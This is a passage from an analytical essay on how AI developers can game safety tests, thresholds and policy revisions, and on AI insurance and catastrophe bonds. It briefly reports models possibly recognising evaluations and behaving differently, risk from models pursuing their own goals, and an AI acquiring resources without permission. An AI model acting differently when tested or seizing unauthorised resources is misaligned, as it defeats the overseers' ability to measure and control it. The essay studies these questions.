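| **3** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 10% |

At k = 2 the best reward falls to 0.2 and society loses four-fifths of the surplus. Gaming itself accounts for only a fifth of that loss. The rest comes from safety work the developer doesn't do, because the reward has to be weak to limit gaming. The score is 1 in every row, so nobody could tell from the score alone whether the developer had done a full unit of safety work or a tenth of one.

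At k = 2, a regulator who ignored gaming and set the reward at 1 would still get a full unit of safety work, along with two units of gaming. The score would be 5, but the surplus would be −1.5, lower than with no reward.

Many safety rules set a pass mark instead of rewarding each point. If the pass mark is 1 and k = 2, the cheapest way to pass is again 0.2 units of real work and 0.4 of gaming, at a cost of 0.1. A developer who refuses to game the test needs a full unit of real work, at a cost of 0.5, or five times as much. That difference matters in an industry where companies race one another.

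### Training toward the test

The most obvious way to raise a score is to train the model on material that resembles the test. This is hard to object to, because a developer that finds a dangerous behaviour ought to train it away. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to test for more behaviours and to use what it learns in training and safeguards. That is a good reason to run tests, but using the results in training makes the next score on the same test weaker evidence of how the model behaves outside it.

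Suppose there are 1,000 ways to try to get a model to help with a crime, and 100 of them work. A tester tries 100 at random and finds that 10 work. If retraining blocks only those 10, the model scores perfectly on a repeat of the test, but its true failure rate has fallen only from 10 per cent to 9. If the retraining generalises, the true rate might be close to zero. The score is the same in both cases, so the tester would need a new sample to distinguish them.

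The evidence that developers inflate scores on purpose is weak. Several leading models had been trained on answers to the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but public problems can end up in training data by accident. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagreed about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the tests. Both cases are reasons to distrust a rising score, but neither shows that a developer deliberately inflated one.

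### Choosing what to report

A developer that can run a test several times can improve its result without changing the model. The invented test used earlier raised an alarm for 80 per cent of dangerous models and missed the other 20 per cent. If its errors were independent between runs, a developer that ran it three times and reported only the best result would raise the miss rate to 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, without falsifying any number.

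Outsiders would struggle to detect this, since an unpublished run leaves no public trace, but they can document how much discretion developers have. GovAI points out that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its risk reports. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to disclose in general terms when it redacts the public version. The revision that added this requirement also narrowed the guaranteed audience for the full version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said it narrowed the audience because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown.

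Some of the measurements also rely on employees' opinions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR questioned the survey evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of automated research, citing its earlier work on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Employees may answer honestly and still misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

A vague threshold can also produce two answers at once. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in a document published with Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, that it did not consider the model to have met the automated-research threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it declared that the threshold had been met, based on expected future models, so both documents can be correct. Anthropic published both, but a company that wanted to report selectively could have published only the one that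 suited it.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety scores go up without any work on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and calculated a capability score from the single weighted combination that best separated the models (the first principal component). This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation among the models. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the two rankings.

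Their results for two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences were:

| Benchmark | Method | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MT-Bench** | Language models grade answers to 80 multi-turn questions | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| **Chatbot Arena** | Users vote between two anonymous models | 0.62 | 0.62 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. This comparison slightly overstates the problem, because a test usually correlates better with a combination of 12 tests than with any one of them. The combination captures 71 per cent of the variation, so a typical capability test should correlate with it at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.71). MT-Bench is close to 0.84, and Chatbot Arena is some way below it.

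Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains. In the effort model, this gaming has a negative cost, because customers pay for capability anyway. Suppose a rule requires a safety score of 70 and each new generation of models gains 8 points through capability alone. A developer at 55 would pass after two generations without doing any safety work. A more capable model can also do more damage if misused, so the score would rise along with the potential harm.

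The gains may still have value despite the correlations. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable models may well cause fewer accidents, and a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and both benchmarks measure which answers people like, which is very different from measuring the risk of weapons or sabotage. The study shows that companies have an opportunity to mislead, but not how many have taken it. The criticism also doesn't apply to tests of dangerous ability, where scores should rise with capability.

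### Staying under a compute threshold

Compute is harder to fake than a test score, but a developer can plan a training run to finish just below a legal threshold. The temptation depends on how far above the threshold the run would otherwise be. An example in Anthropic's policy assumes that training methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could wait about a month and train an equally capable model with 10²⁵, the European threshold. A developer planning 10²⁶ operations would have to wait just over two years.

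Compute thresholds should therefore cover the leading companies well and those just behind them poorly. Avoidance doesn't always harm the public. A developer that halves the compute for a training run and doesn't compensate in other ways ends up with a weaker model, which may be what the regulator wanted.

This argument rests on incentives, not on documented cases. One way to look for avoidance would be to check whether unusually many models fall just under the threshold, as economists do with incomes just under a tax band. That requires reliable compute figures, which developers often keep private. Ren and colleagues had figures for only 21 of their 26 chat models, and where no published figure existed they used the formula

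training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold. If the true token count were 5 per cent higher, the total would be above the threshold.

A company's own policy can reduce what it gains by keeping a model under a legal threshold. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties, and that framework depends on the compute thresholds in law. The company's Preparedness Framework does not, so OpenAI's own rules would still require it to test a model just under a legal threshold, although it can change those rules.

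### Revising the threshold

A developer that sets its own threshold can also change the threshold instead of the score. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies whose policies provide for updates, and eight whose policies set conditions for halting development. Some revision is necessary, since nobody in 2023 could have specified good tests for the models of 2026. But the company that decides whether a threshold needs correcting would also face the consequences of crossing it.

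The main changes at three companies have gone in both directions. The third column is a judgement.

| Company and date | Change | Direction | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | Allows release of high-risk models with safeguards; moves manipulation out of the framework | Looser | Sharper focus on the risks that matter most |
| **Anthropic, May 2025** | Excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Looser | Jailbreaks are a likelier route to misuse than theft |
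| **Google DeepMind, September 2025** | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation; extends safety reviews to large internal deployments | Tighter | New research on manipulation; risks from internal use |
| **Anthropic, February 2026** | Drops its pause commitment and the lower of two research thresholds; adds regular risk reports | Looser, with more disclosure | Ambiguous thresholds; limits of acting alone |
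| **Google DeepMind, April 2026** | Adds earlier warning levels; raises a security standard | Tighter | Spotting less extreme risks sooner |
| **Anthropic, May 2026** | Redefines its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Disputed | Closer match to the threat |

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI release a high-risk model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, so how much looser the rule became depends on how well those steps work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the change as a move towards stronger safeguard requirements.

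The 2025 framework also limits which risks count. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria a capability must meet, one of which is that the danger is measurable. This keeps the framework testable, but it excludes any danger that nobody can measure, however serious. OpenAI said it would handle manipulation outside the framework, through terms of service that limit political campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring use after release. Five months later, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had developed ways to identify and evaluate it. Since the two companies made opposite choices about the same hazard, a missing threshold is weak evidence that a danger is small.

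Under OpenAI's version, the company may also change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). One careless developer could then lower the standard for a careful one. Anthropic's current policy has conditions that work the other way. For example, Anthropic promises to meet or exceed its competitors' safety measures if there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have good ones.

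Anthropic's policy revisions are the best documented, and the timing of some invites suspicion. In 2024 Anthropic admitted to finishing a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than well. In May 2025 it both narrowed a security standard and first put it into effect. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job, and two weeks later it dropped that threshold from its policy. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals of their own.

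Anthropic appears to have changed the threshold as its models reached it, but some evidence supports a more charitable reading. It had already published a sabotage report for the model in question, without conceding that the model had crossed the threshold, and the new policy promised risk reports every three to six months. In its account of the rewrite, Anthropic said that preset levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. GovAI's reviewers disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive, particularly because they thought the risk reports and a new public list of safety goals partly made up for what the policy had lost. On balance, they also preferred honesty about the company's constraints to commitments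 that nobody would keep.

GovAI also reports that crossing one of the old policy's higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or to pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. This incentive follows directly from the effort model, because a bigger penalty makes a score more worth gaming. A threshold that depends on judgement is also easy to game.

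Later changes are harder to classify. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that the revised threshold for new biological weapons considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and ignores other routes to the same harm. He finds the new wording on automated research harder to follow but acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a higher security standard for misuse risks that adds protection against insiders, whom Anthropic had partly excluded. The two standards start from different baselines, so this difference doesn't show that Google DeepMind is better protected.

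OpenAI is revising its framework again, this time apparently to make it stricter. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It says a framework for this is still in preparation.

### When a gameable measure is still worth having

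A weak incentive can be better than none, even when developers can manipulate the measure it is tied to. In the effort model, the amount of real safety work equals the reward, so any reward above zero produces some. Society is better off than with no reward as long as the reward is below 2/(1 + k²), which is 0.4 when k = 2.

This result depends on gaming not displacing real work. The model gives each kind of work its own cost, but in practice the same few researchers may do both. Suppose that a developer would do 0.5 units of safety work for its own reasons, that k is 2, and that combining the two kinds of work adds cag to the cost, with c = 0.6. While the reward is small, it pays only for real work, which climbs to 0.71 at a reward of 0.21. Gaming then becomes worthwhile, and real work follows

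a = [0.5 + b(1 − ck)]/(1 − c²).

Because ck is 1.2, the term in b is negative and real work falls as the reward rises. It is back to 0.5 at a reward of 0.9 and falls to 0.47 at a reward of 1, which is less than the developer would have done with no incentive. If c were below 0.5, a stronger reward would never reduce real work.

For a measure to encourage real safety work, that work also has to improve the score. It does on a test of safeguards, because a better filter blocks more attacks. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content, to meet its standard for chemical and biological weapons. Better safeguards don't lower the score on a test of dangerous ability, because the underlying model is still just as able. A developer that wants a lower score has to test less thoroughly, remove the ability or build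 a weaker model. Such a test encourages safety work only if a high score leads to a requirement for safeguards that the developer can realistically build, giving it an alternative to hiding the ability.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 is a good example of a company acting on its own threshold. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it began to monitor all use of the model with tools. Previously it had required this only for training and evaluations. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computation as the work it covers. The company also applied its strictest security rules to Astra, though many of the model's workloads did not yet meet them in mid-August. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating.

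The threshold was not the only reason for what OpenAI did that summer. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. It attributed the slowdown to rapid research progress and a recent security incident as well as to the evidence about Astra. Still, OpenAI's own assessment found that the model reached Critical, even though the company had a strong commercial reason to find that it fell short.

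Anthropic declared that its automated-research threshold had been met nine months after it removed the implied commitment to pause. Eadicicco reports that it then paused the general release of new advanced models anyway. The sequence fits the idea that a company reports more candidly when candour has milder consequences for it, but Anthropic's models had also improved a great deal in those nine months, and that alone could explain the declaration.

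## Deployers, insurers and reliance on a passed test

Like developers, companies that deploy an AI system, or use it in their own business, react to safety tests. They may take a passed test as a reason to drop other precautions. Buying insurance can have the same effect.

### When a good test increases harm

Angela, the Ghanaian maize farmer whose drought policy paid nothing after locusts and floods, lost much more than her premium of 100 cedis. Morsink and colleagues note that without insurance, she might not have borrowed to buy better seed, fertiliser and pesticides. The floods would still have destroyed her crop, but she would have had no loan to repay. Her neighbour Astrid, who has no savings, may not be able to afford the next premium.

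Taking the loan was reasonable, since drought had caused most of Angela's losses over the previous ten years. But she gave up the safety of having no debt in return for cover against drought alone, and was then hit by a different hazard.

The same arithmetic applies to a company deploying AI. Let p be the probability that a deployment would cause harm if nobody took precautions, and H the size of that harm. The test has a miss rate of m, and the company's other precautions let through a share s of the harm.

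1. Before it adopts the test, the company relies on its other precautions, and the expected harm is p × s × H.
2. The company then adopts the test and drops those precautions whenever the system passes. If every alarm prevents the harm, harm occurs only after a miss, and the expected harm is p × m × H.
3. The harm has therefore increased if m is greater than s.

Since p and H cancel out, the rule is the same for rare and common harms. Take the invented test from earlier, which misses 20 of 100 dangerous cases among 10,000, and suppose that review by the company's staff lets through 10 per cent of the harm:

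| Precautions | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|
| **None** | 100 |
| **Staff review alone** | 10 |
| **Test, with review dropped after a pass** | 20 |
| **Test and review together** | 2 |

The test prevents four-fifths of the harm, but adopting it doubles the harm because it replaces a better safeguard. The last row assumes that the test and the reviewers make independent mistakes. If they miss the same cases, the combined figure could be as high as 10. If acting on an alarm prevents only a share e of the detected harm, the company is worse off whenever 1 − e(1 − m) is greater than s. When e is 90 per cent, the test lets through 28 per cent of the harm instead of 20.

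Relaxing precautions after a pass can still be sensible, because they cost money. Suppose each harmful outcome costs $10 million. Without the test, staff review prevents 90 harmful outcomes in 10,000 deployments, so it is worth up to $90,000 per deployment. After a pass, it prevents 18 in 8,930 and is worth about $20,000 per deployment. A company would then be right to drop a review that costs $50,000 per deployment, but should keep one that costs $5,000.

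That calculation counts everyone's losses. If the company bears only a fifth of the harm, a review after a pass is worth about $4,000 to it, so it will drop a $5,000 review that saves society $20,000. Insurance that paid four-fifths of the company's own losses would weaken its incentive to do the review in the same way, unless the insurer required it.

There is little direct evidence of how often companies rely on insurance instead of testing an AI product themselves, but some insurers encourage it. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Munich Re tells AI vendors that insurance can shorten their sales cycles, and asks why anyone would run a lengthy proof of concept (a trial in the buyer's own business) "when the outcome is insured". Munich Re examines the model before insuring it, which gives the buyer some assurance, but past performance data may not show how well the model will work with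 a new customer's data and staff.

Delaying the use of AI is also a precaution against its errors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which about 60 per cent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors, and it presents insurance as a way to give businesses the confidence to go ahead. Greater use would be an improvement if the insurance also led to better safeguards, but if it only covered losses, companies would deploy more systems with the same faults.

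### Cover that pays on measured performance

Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. A vendor can use the cover to back a guarantee to its customers, and a company can insure a model it runs itself. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a guarantee that a system will catch at least 99 per cent of fraudulent transactions. The insurer studies how the vendor built and monitors the model, estimates the chance of underperformance from past data, and sets the premium accordingly.

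Mosaic, an insurer based in Bermuda, began selling a version of this cover in 2026 with a limit of €15 million. Its head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that each policy states its own threshold (*Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*). A vendor might promise to value a property within 10 per cent of its sale price, or to detect 95 per cent of manufacturing defects. The parties check whether the model met the threshold by comparing its predictions with what happened.

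Munich Re's *aiSure*, a page about its range of AI policies, calls the structure of the Mosaic cover "parametric-like", but the likeness is only partial. Under Munich Re's design for generative AI, the policy pays only if damage occurs and the model's measured performance is also worse than the agreed threshold. This prevents the false alarms of index insurance, where a policy pays without damage, but not the misses, where damage occurs and the policy doesn't pay because the threshold wasn't crossed. In the Indian crop data, 92 per cent of significant payments went out in good years, so a similar condition there would have saved most of the cost, though somebody would have had to inspect the fields.

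Some misses are intentional, because insurers leave the expected errors with the buyer. Prosiegel, a Munich Re underwriter, explains in the presentation *Insuring AI* (2023) that the company insures errors above the expected rate, much as reinsurance covers losses above the expected level. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025) describes a liability policy that works the same way. A single mistake does not trigger a payment, but a fall in a chatbot's accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent could. A tribunal made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. The policy would have covered that loss only if the chatbot had performed worse than expected.

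A threshold on the error rate does not account for the size of each error. Suppose that a vendor guarantees to catch 98 per cent of 10,000 attempted frauds, most of them worth $1,000. In one year the system misses 300, which breaches the guarantee and costs the customer $300,000. In another it misses only 150, but one of those is worth $5 million. The loss in the second year is about 17 times as large, but the insurance policy on the guarantee pays nothing because the system caught 98.5 per cent. The threshold also does not account for growth in use. A chatbot that is always 95 per cent accurate makes ten times as many mistakes when it answers ten times as many questions, but its error rate stays the same.

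Measurement error also matters, especially for small customers. With only 500 attempted frauds a year, a system that truly catches 98.5 per cent would appear to miss a 98 per cent guarantee in about 14 per cent of years, and one that truly catches 97.5 per cent would appear to meet it in about 29 per cent. Both figures assume somebody eventually discovers every fraud. A fraud that nobody notices costs the customer money without lowering the measured catch rate.

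The agreed measure of discrimination may not match the law. Researchers have many definitions of fairness, some of them incompatible, and Munich Re warns that a company can lose a lawsuit even if its model scores well on the chosen one. If the policy pays only when the score is bad, it won't cover the company's large legal bill. The insurer can reduce this mismatch by choosing a measure close to the one courts use, but courts have not yet settled on one.

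A company that builds its product on someone else's model faces a further problem, because the provider may update the model without explaining what changed. Munich Re therefore reserves the right to pause the cover, move the threshold or change the price when it detects or expects a significant fall in the underlying model's performance. This is reasonable for an insurer that can't control the provider. But a customer who stopped checking the system's output because it was insured could lose the cover just when the output got worse.

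*Underwriting the Agent Economy* goes further and recommends that ordinary policies exclude failures of the underlying model for now. Three providers account for over 80 per cent of the business market, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. The paper acknowledges that without proper technical logs, nobody may be able to tell whether a loss came from the provider's model or the customer's setup. It would then be unclear whether the exclusion applied to a particular claim.

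Outages are easier to measure than poor performance. Parametrix's *Critical Systems Outage Insurance* offers parametric cover for interrupted computer systems, with waiting periods from two hours and limits of up to $150 million, about ten times Mosaic's limit for poor performance. An outage policy also leaves some failures uncovered, such as an outage that ends after 110 minutes or a system that stays online but gives wrong answers all day.

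Terms vary considerably between products. Besides the policy tied to a fall in accuracy, Armilla's *AI Insurance* offers vendors a warranty that pays when a system fails to meet agreed measures. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They relied on insurers' public claims and treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound, because the contracts may cover less. Buyers of general policies may also have less AI cover than they think. A broker quoted by Armilla said that a technology policy covering $5 million of losses might cap AI liabilities at $25,000, or 0.5 per cent of that amount.

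### A catastrophe bond priced by a safety index

Munich Re describes its cover as suited to frequent, small losses. For catastrophes, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds, each through a separate legal entity that would hold investors' money in safe assets. Every year the developer would pay investors a base rate plus a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of the developer's safety practices. Developers with better scores would pay less.

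The proposal estimates an expected loss of 2 per cent of the invested money a year. Investors would also receive a reward for risk of four to six times the expected loss, which is high by the standards of existing catastrophe bonds because AI risk is new and uncertain. The annual payment would therefore range from 2 + (4 × 2) = 10 per cent to 2 + (6 × 2) = 14 per cent of the invested money. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support roughly $350 million ($50m/0.14) to $500 million ($50m/0.10) of cover.

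The payment is five to seven times the expected loss, far above Clarke's limit of 1.75 for maize insurance, but his limit depends on how often a policy pays. If every payout takes the whole principal, an expected loss of 2 per cent means a payout about once in 50 years, and his condition rules out buying the bond only if it would pay in fewer than 10 to 14 per cent of catastrophes. A cautious buyer could accept a very high markup on a rare payment that usually comes when needed. Large companies are less cautious than farmers, though. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats them as typically neutral towards risk, and a neutral buyer has no purely financial reason to pay five dollars for every dollar it expects back. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could make the bonds a condition of a licence.

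The design has two indices, and both can be wrong. The price index can misstate how likely a developer is to cause a catastrophe, since it relies on the kinds of tests and audits that developers can influence. The payout trigger can fail to fire when a catastrophe happens. These errors can cancel out for the investors while both harm the public. Suppose that a developer with a good score pays the lowest rate, 10 per cent, which assumes a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe a year. Its true chance is 4 per cent, but the trigger fires in only a quarter of catastrophes, so the investors face a 1 per cent chance of loss, half of what the price assumed. The developer gets cheap cover and a certificate of safety, so neither party has much reason to complain. The public, however, faces twice the expected danger, and the bond pays nothing in three out of four catastrophes.

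The proposal discusses several triggers without choosing one. Court awards would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to resources above a set amount without permission, would be fast but might not indicate a catastrophe. If the two were combined, the money would go into escrow after the measurable event and be released once a court confirms liability. This protects the fund if the developer goes bankrupt in the meantime, but it makes the bond more likely to pay nothing after a catastrophe. If the measurable event precedes 70 per cent of catastrophes and courts confirm liability in 60 per cent of those cases (both figures are invented), the bond pays in only 42 per cent of catastrophes. Victims would also wait as long as for an ordinary court award.

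The last option would pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total. Nobody would have to prove whose model was responsible, but developers would share the cost of one another's failures. Suppose a precaution costs one developer $1 million a year and cuts expected payouts by $3 million. If the developer gets the whole saving through lower bond payments, it will take the precaution. If five developers share the saving equally, it gets only $600,000 and will not take the precaution. AI Frontiers argues that the safety index could restore the incentive. A discount of more than $400,000 would be enough here, but only for precautions that the index can detect. An industry-wide trigger makes the accuracy of that index more important.

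The strength of the incentive would depend on the amount of cover. For $10 million a year, each developer gets between $71 million and $100 million of cover. Suppose the best-rated developer pays 10 per cent and the worst-rated 14 per cent, a spread that the proposal does not specify. On $100 million of cover, moving from worst to best would save a developer $4 million a year. AI Frontiers says leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so this saving would hardly affect their plans. Even a payout of the whole $500 million would be only half of the $1 billion in damage at which a risk counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53. The proposal treats these sums as a starting point and suggests the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

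### Bonds whose issuers choose the trigger

A rival proposal, for "AI risk bonds", would let each developer choose its own trigger. Its supporters argue that nobody can list in advance all the ways AI might misbehave, and that a fixed list would soon be out of date. Before selling a bond, the developer would have to state exactly which outcome it covers. Auditors would rate the developer and its trigger, and investors would demand a higher return if the trigger was too vague, too narrow or too lenient.

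Investors would probably punish vagueness, because a vague trigger makes their losses hard to predict and invites lawsuits. Narrowness is different. Investors lose money when the trigger is met, so a trigger that hardly ever fires suits them very well. A simple pricing model shows this. If F is the chance that the trigger is met and investors then lose everything, an investor who cares only about the average return will accept the bond when

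R × (1 − F) = r,

where R is what the bond repays per dollar if the trigger is not met, and r is what a safe investment repays. Suppose that r is 1.04 and that a catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance of happening. A bond that pays in every catastrophe must offer 1.04/0.95, a return of 9.5 per cent. A bond that pays in only one catastrophe out of five has an F of 1 per cent, and must offer 1.04/0.99, or 5.1 per cent. The developer saves almost half of its annual cost by choosing a trigger that leaves four-fifths of catastrophes uncovered.

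Cautious investors would want a higher return than this in both cases, but they would still accept a lower one from the narrower bond. The market therefore favours triggers that miss harms and leave victims unpaid over triggers that cost investors money through false alarms. An auditor could correct this only by rating victims' protection separately from investors' risk, and a regulator would then have to set a minimum rating for victims' protection. On its own, a poor rating for narrowness would puzzle an investor who could see from the contract that the bond was safe.

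Each bond covers one developer, so the proposal avoids the diluted incentives of an industry-wide trigger. But the returns on different bonds are hard to compare. A return of 5.1 per cent might mean that the developer is careful or that its bond covers almost nothing. A common trigger would make the returns more informative, but it would give up the flexibility that is the scheme's main attraction.

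The case for disclosure is stronger. If investors expect an AI system to do well on the whole but are unsure how badly it might go wrong, reliable information that narrows the range of outcomes makes a disaster seem less likely, so they accept a lower return. A developer with good news therefore gains by publishing it. The audits would have to be compulsory and the auditors independent, because a developer with bad news has reason to withhold it.

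### When AI shares fall at the same time

Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricane losses are largely unrelated to stock market returns. An AI catastrophe large enough to trigger a bond would probably cause AI shares to fall sharply, so investors would lose on both at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites an estimate that AI companies account for about three-quarters of the returns on America's main share index since late 2022, so even investors with broad portfolios have a lot at stake. The simple pricing model above omits this correlation, so it understates what investors would charge under either proposal.

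AI Frontiers describes this as an opportunity, because an investor could collect the payments on the bond while betting against technology shares. But the hedge is expensive. If a catastrophe wiped out a $100 million bond and cut AI shares by 30 per cent, the investor would need to have bet against $333 million of shares to recover the full loss. If the shares rose by 10 per cent in a normal year, the bet would lose $33 million, while the bond would pay at most $14 million. The payments would cover the bet's losses only if shares rose by about 4 per cent or less. A smaller bet would lose less when shares rose, but would recover only part of the $100 million after a catastrophe.

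The hedge also has basis risk in the term's original sense. Shares might barely move after an event that triggers the bond, or the catastrophe might affect only one company's shares. Investors would pass the cost of these problems on to developers.

For the same reason, a failed sale would be hard to interpret. AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, it would be a sign that the danger is greater than developers or regulators assume. That might be true, but investors could also refuse because they distrust the trigger, already own too many AI shares, or suspect that the developer knows something they don't.

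The link with share prices is a good argument for having a fund of some kind, however well or badly its price measures risk. A developer's shares would fall just when it owed money to victims, and it might be unable to pay, but money that investors had already put aside would still be there.

### Do insurers reduce risk?

Both bond proposals assume that a price can make developers more careful. Insurers have a mixed record of doing this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* weighs moral hazard, the tendency of insured customers to take less care, against the inspections, safety conditions, deductibles and cheaper premiums that insurers can use to encourage care. Harm falls only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

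The article finds the most potential where companies already take too little care. One reason is that a company can't lose more than it owns. A developer with $10 billion in assets that might cause $100 billion of damage has a financial reason to worry about only a tenth of it. An insurer that covers the next $20 billion has its own reason to prevent the accident. Competition and overconfident founders can also lead to too little care. According to the article, the benefit is likely to be smaller for small risks and for accidents that hurt a company's own customers, because those customers can take their business elsewhere.

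American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical goods, and building codes later adopted many of its standards. One standard, for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking, dates from 1996 and entered the national electrical code in 1999. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Other changes in homes and wiring may explain part of the fall. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* counts insurance among America's most effective safety regulators.

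Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent, and the risks of AI are more like those of cyberattacks than those of faulty wiring. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' exposure to cyberattacks. Insurers had poor data because companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, and the data went out of date as attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

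Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They mostly used long questionnaires, which could establish that a company had a safeguard but not whether its staff had set it up properly. Better inspections would have annoyed customers, who could go to a less demanding competitor. So insurers based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, and a company could invest heavily in security and still pay much the same. This is basis risk in the premium, because revenue and industry hardly tracked the risk being insured.

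Some of the insurers' help reduced legal liability without reducing harm. They brought in lawyers soon after an attack to keep information out of later lawsuits, and those lawyers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place. As a result, insurers lost the evidence they needed to learn which safeguards worked. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar behaviour if lawmakers impose more liability on AI companies, except for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and common enough to provide good data.

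The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Schwarcz and Wolff describe what insurers tend to do in an ordinary competitive market. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accepts that such a market probably won't produce the intended benefits in frontier AI. It therefore favours having the developers under its proposed insurance mandate use a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. A single insurer would not lose customers by inspecting them closely, and with only a handful of customers it could afford to send experts instead of questionnaires. An insurer owned by only one developer would not satisfy the mandate.

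That would fix the competitive problem and some of the measurement problem, but it would not supply a record of past catastrophes, and an insurer owned by developers might be lenient with them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers can use test scores to set prices when claims data is missing. It also concedes that standard benchmarks are imprecise and more useful for sorting applicants than for pricing a particular deployment. Faults in the tests would carry over into the insurer's price, as they would into the bond's price index. Cristian Trout wrote the article, led the work on *Underwriting the Agent Economy* and works for an AI insurance company, so the two publications are not independent endorsements of the idea.

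The stronger case for a specialised insurer is that it would have access to more than the scores and would risk losing money if it relied on them alone. Nuclear power has a mutual insurer of this kind, which, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, has played an important part in the industry's self-regulation. The same approach may or may not work for AI, because reactors change slowly and a developer's models change every few months.

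Governments can rely too heavily on insurance as well. If a legislature required developers to buy cover and dropped other safety rules in return, harm would rise whenever insurers prevented less of it than those rules would have. Schwarcz and Wolff think American regulators made a comparable mistake with cybersecurity. The regulators assumed that companies, led by their insurers, would collect data on attacks, so they delayed requiring companies to report them. Insurers tried for more than two decades to collect this data and failed. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore prefer the approach of California's SB 53, which requires AI developers to report serious incidents but limits the penalty for even a major one to $1 million.

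## Ways to reduce or cover the mismatch

Incident reports could eventually improve a trigger, but they take years to accumulate. In the meantime, insurers can deal with a poor index by selling extra cover for the losses it misses, checking its readings, combining it with another index or correcting the assumptions behind it. Each of these has a counterpart in AI safety, and each brings back some of the cost or delay that the index was meant to avoid.

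### Cover for the gap

Gap insurance pays the difference between the buyer's actual loss and the payout from an index contract. Doherty and Richter (2002), in *Moral Hazard, Basis Risk, and Gap Insurance*, study a buyer who can combine the two, such as an insurer protecting itself against large claims. If the index contract has no transaction costs and the index is positively correlated with losses, the buyer always takes some of both. With transaction costs, the result depends heavily on their size.

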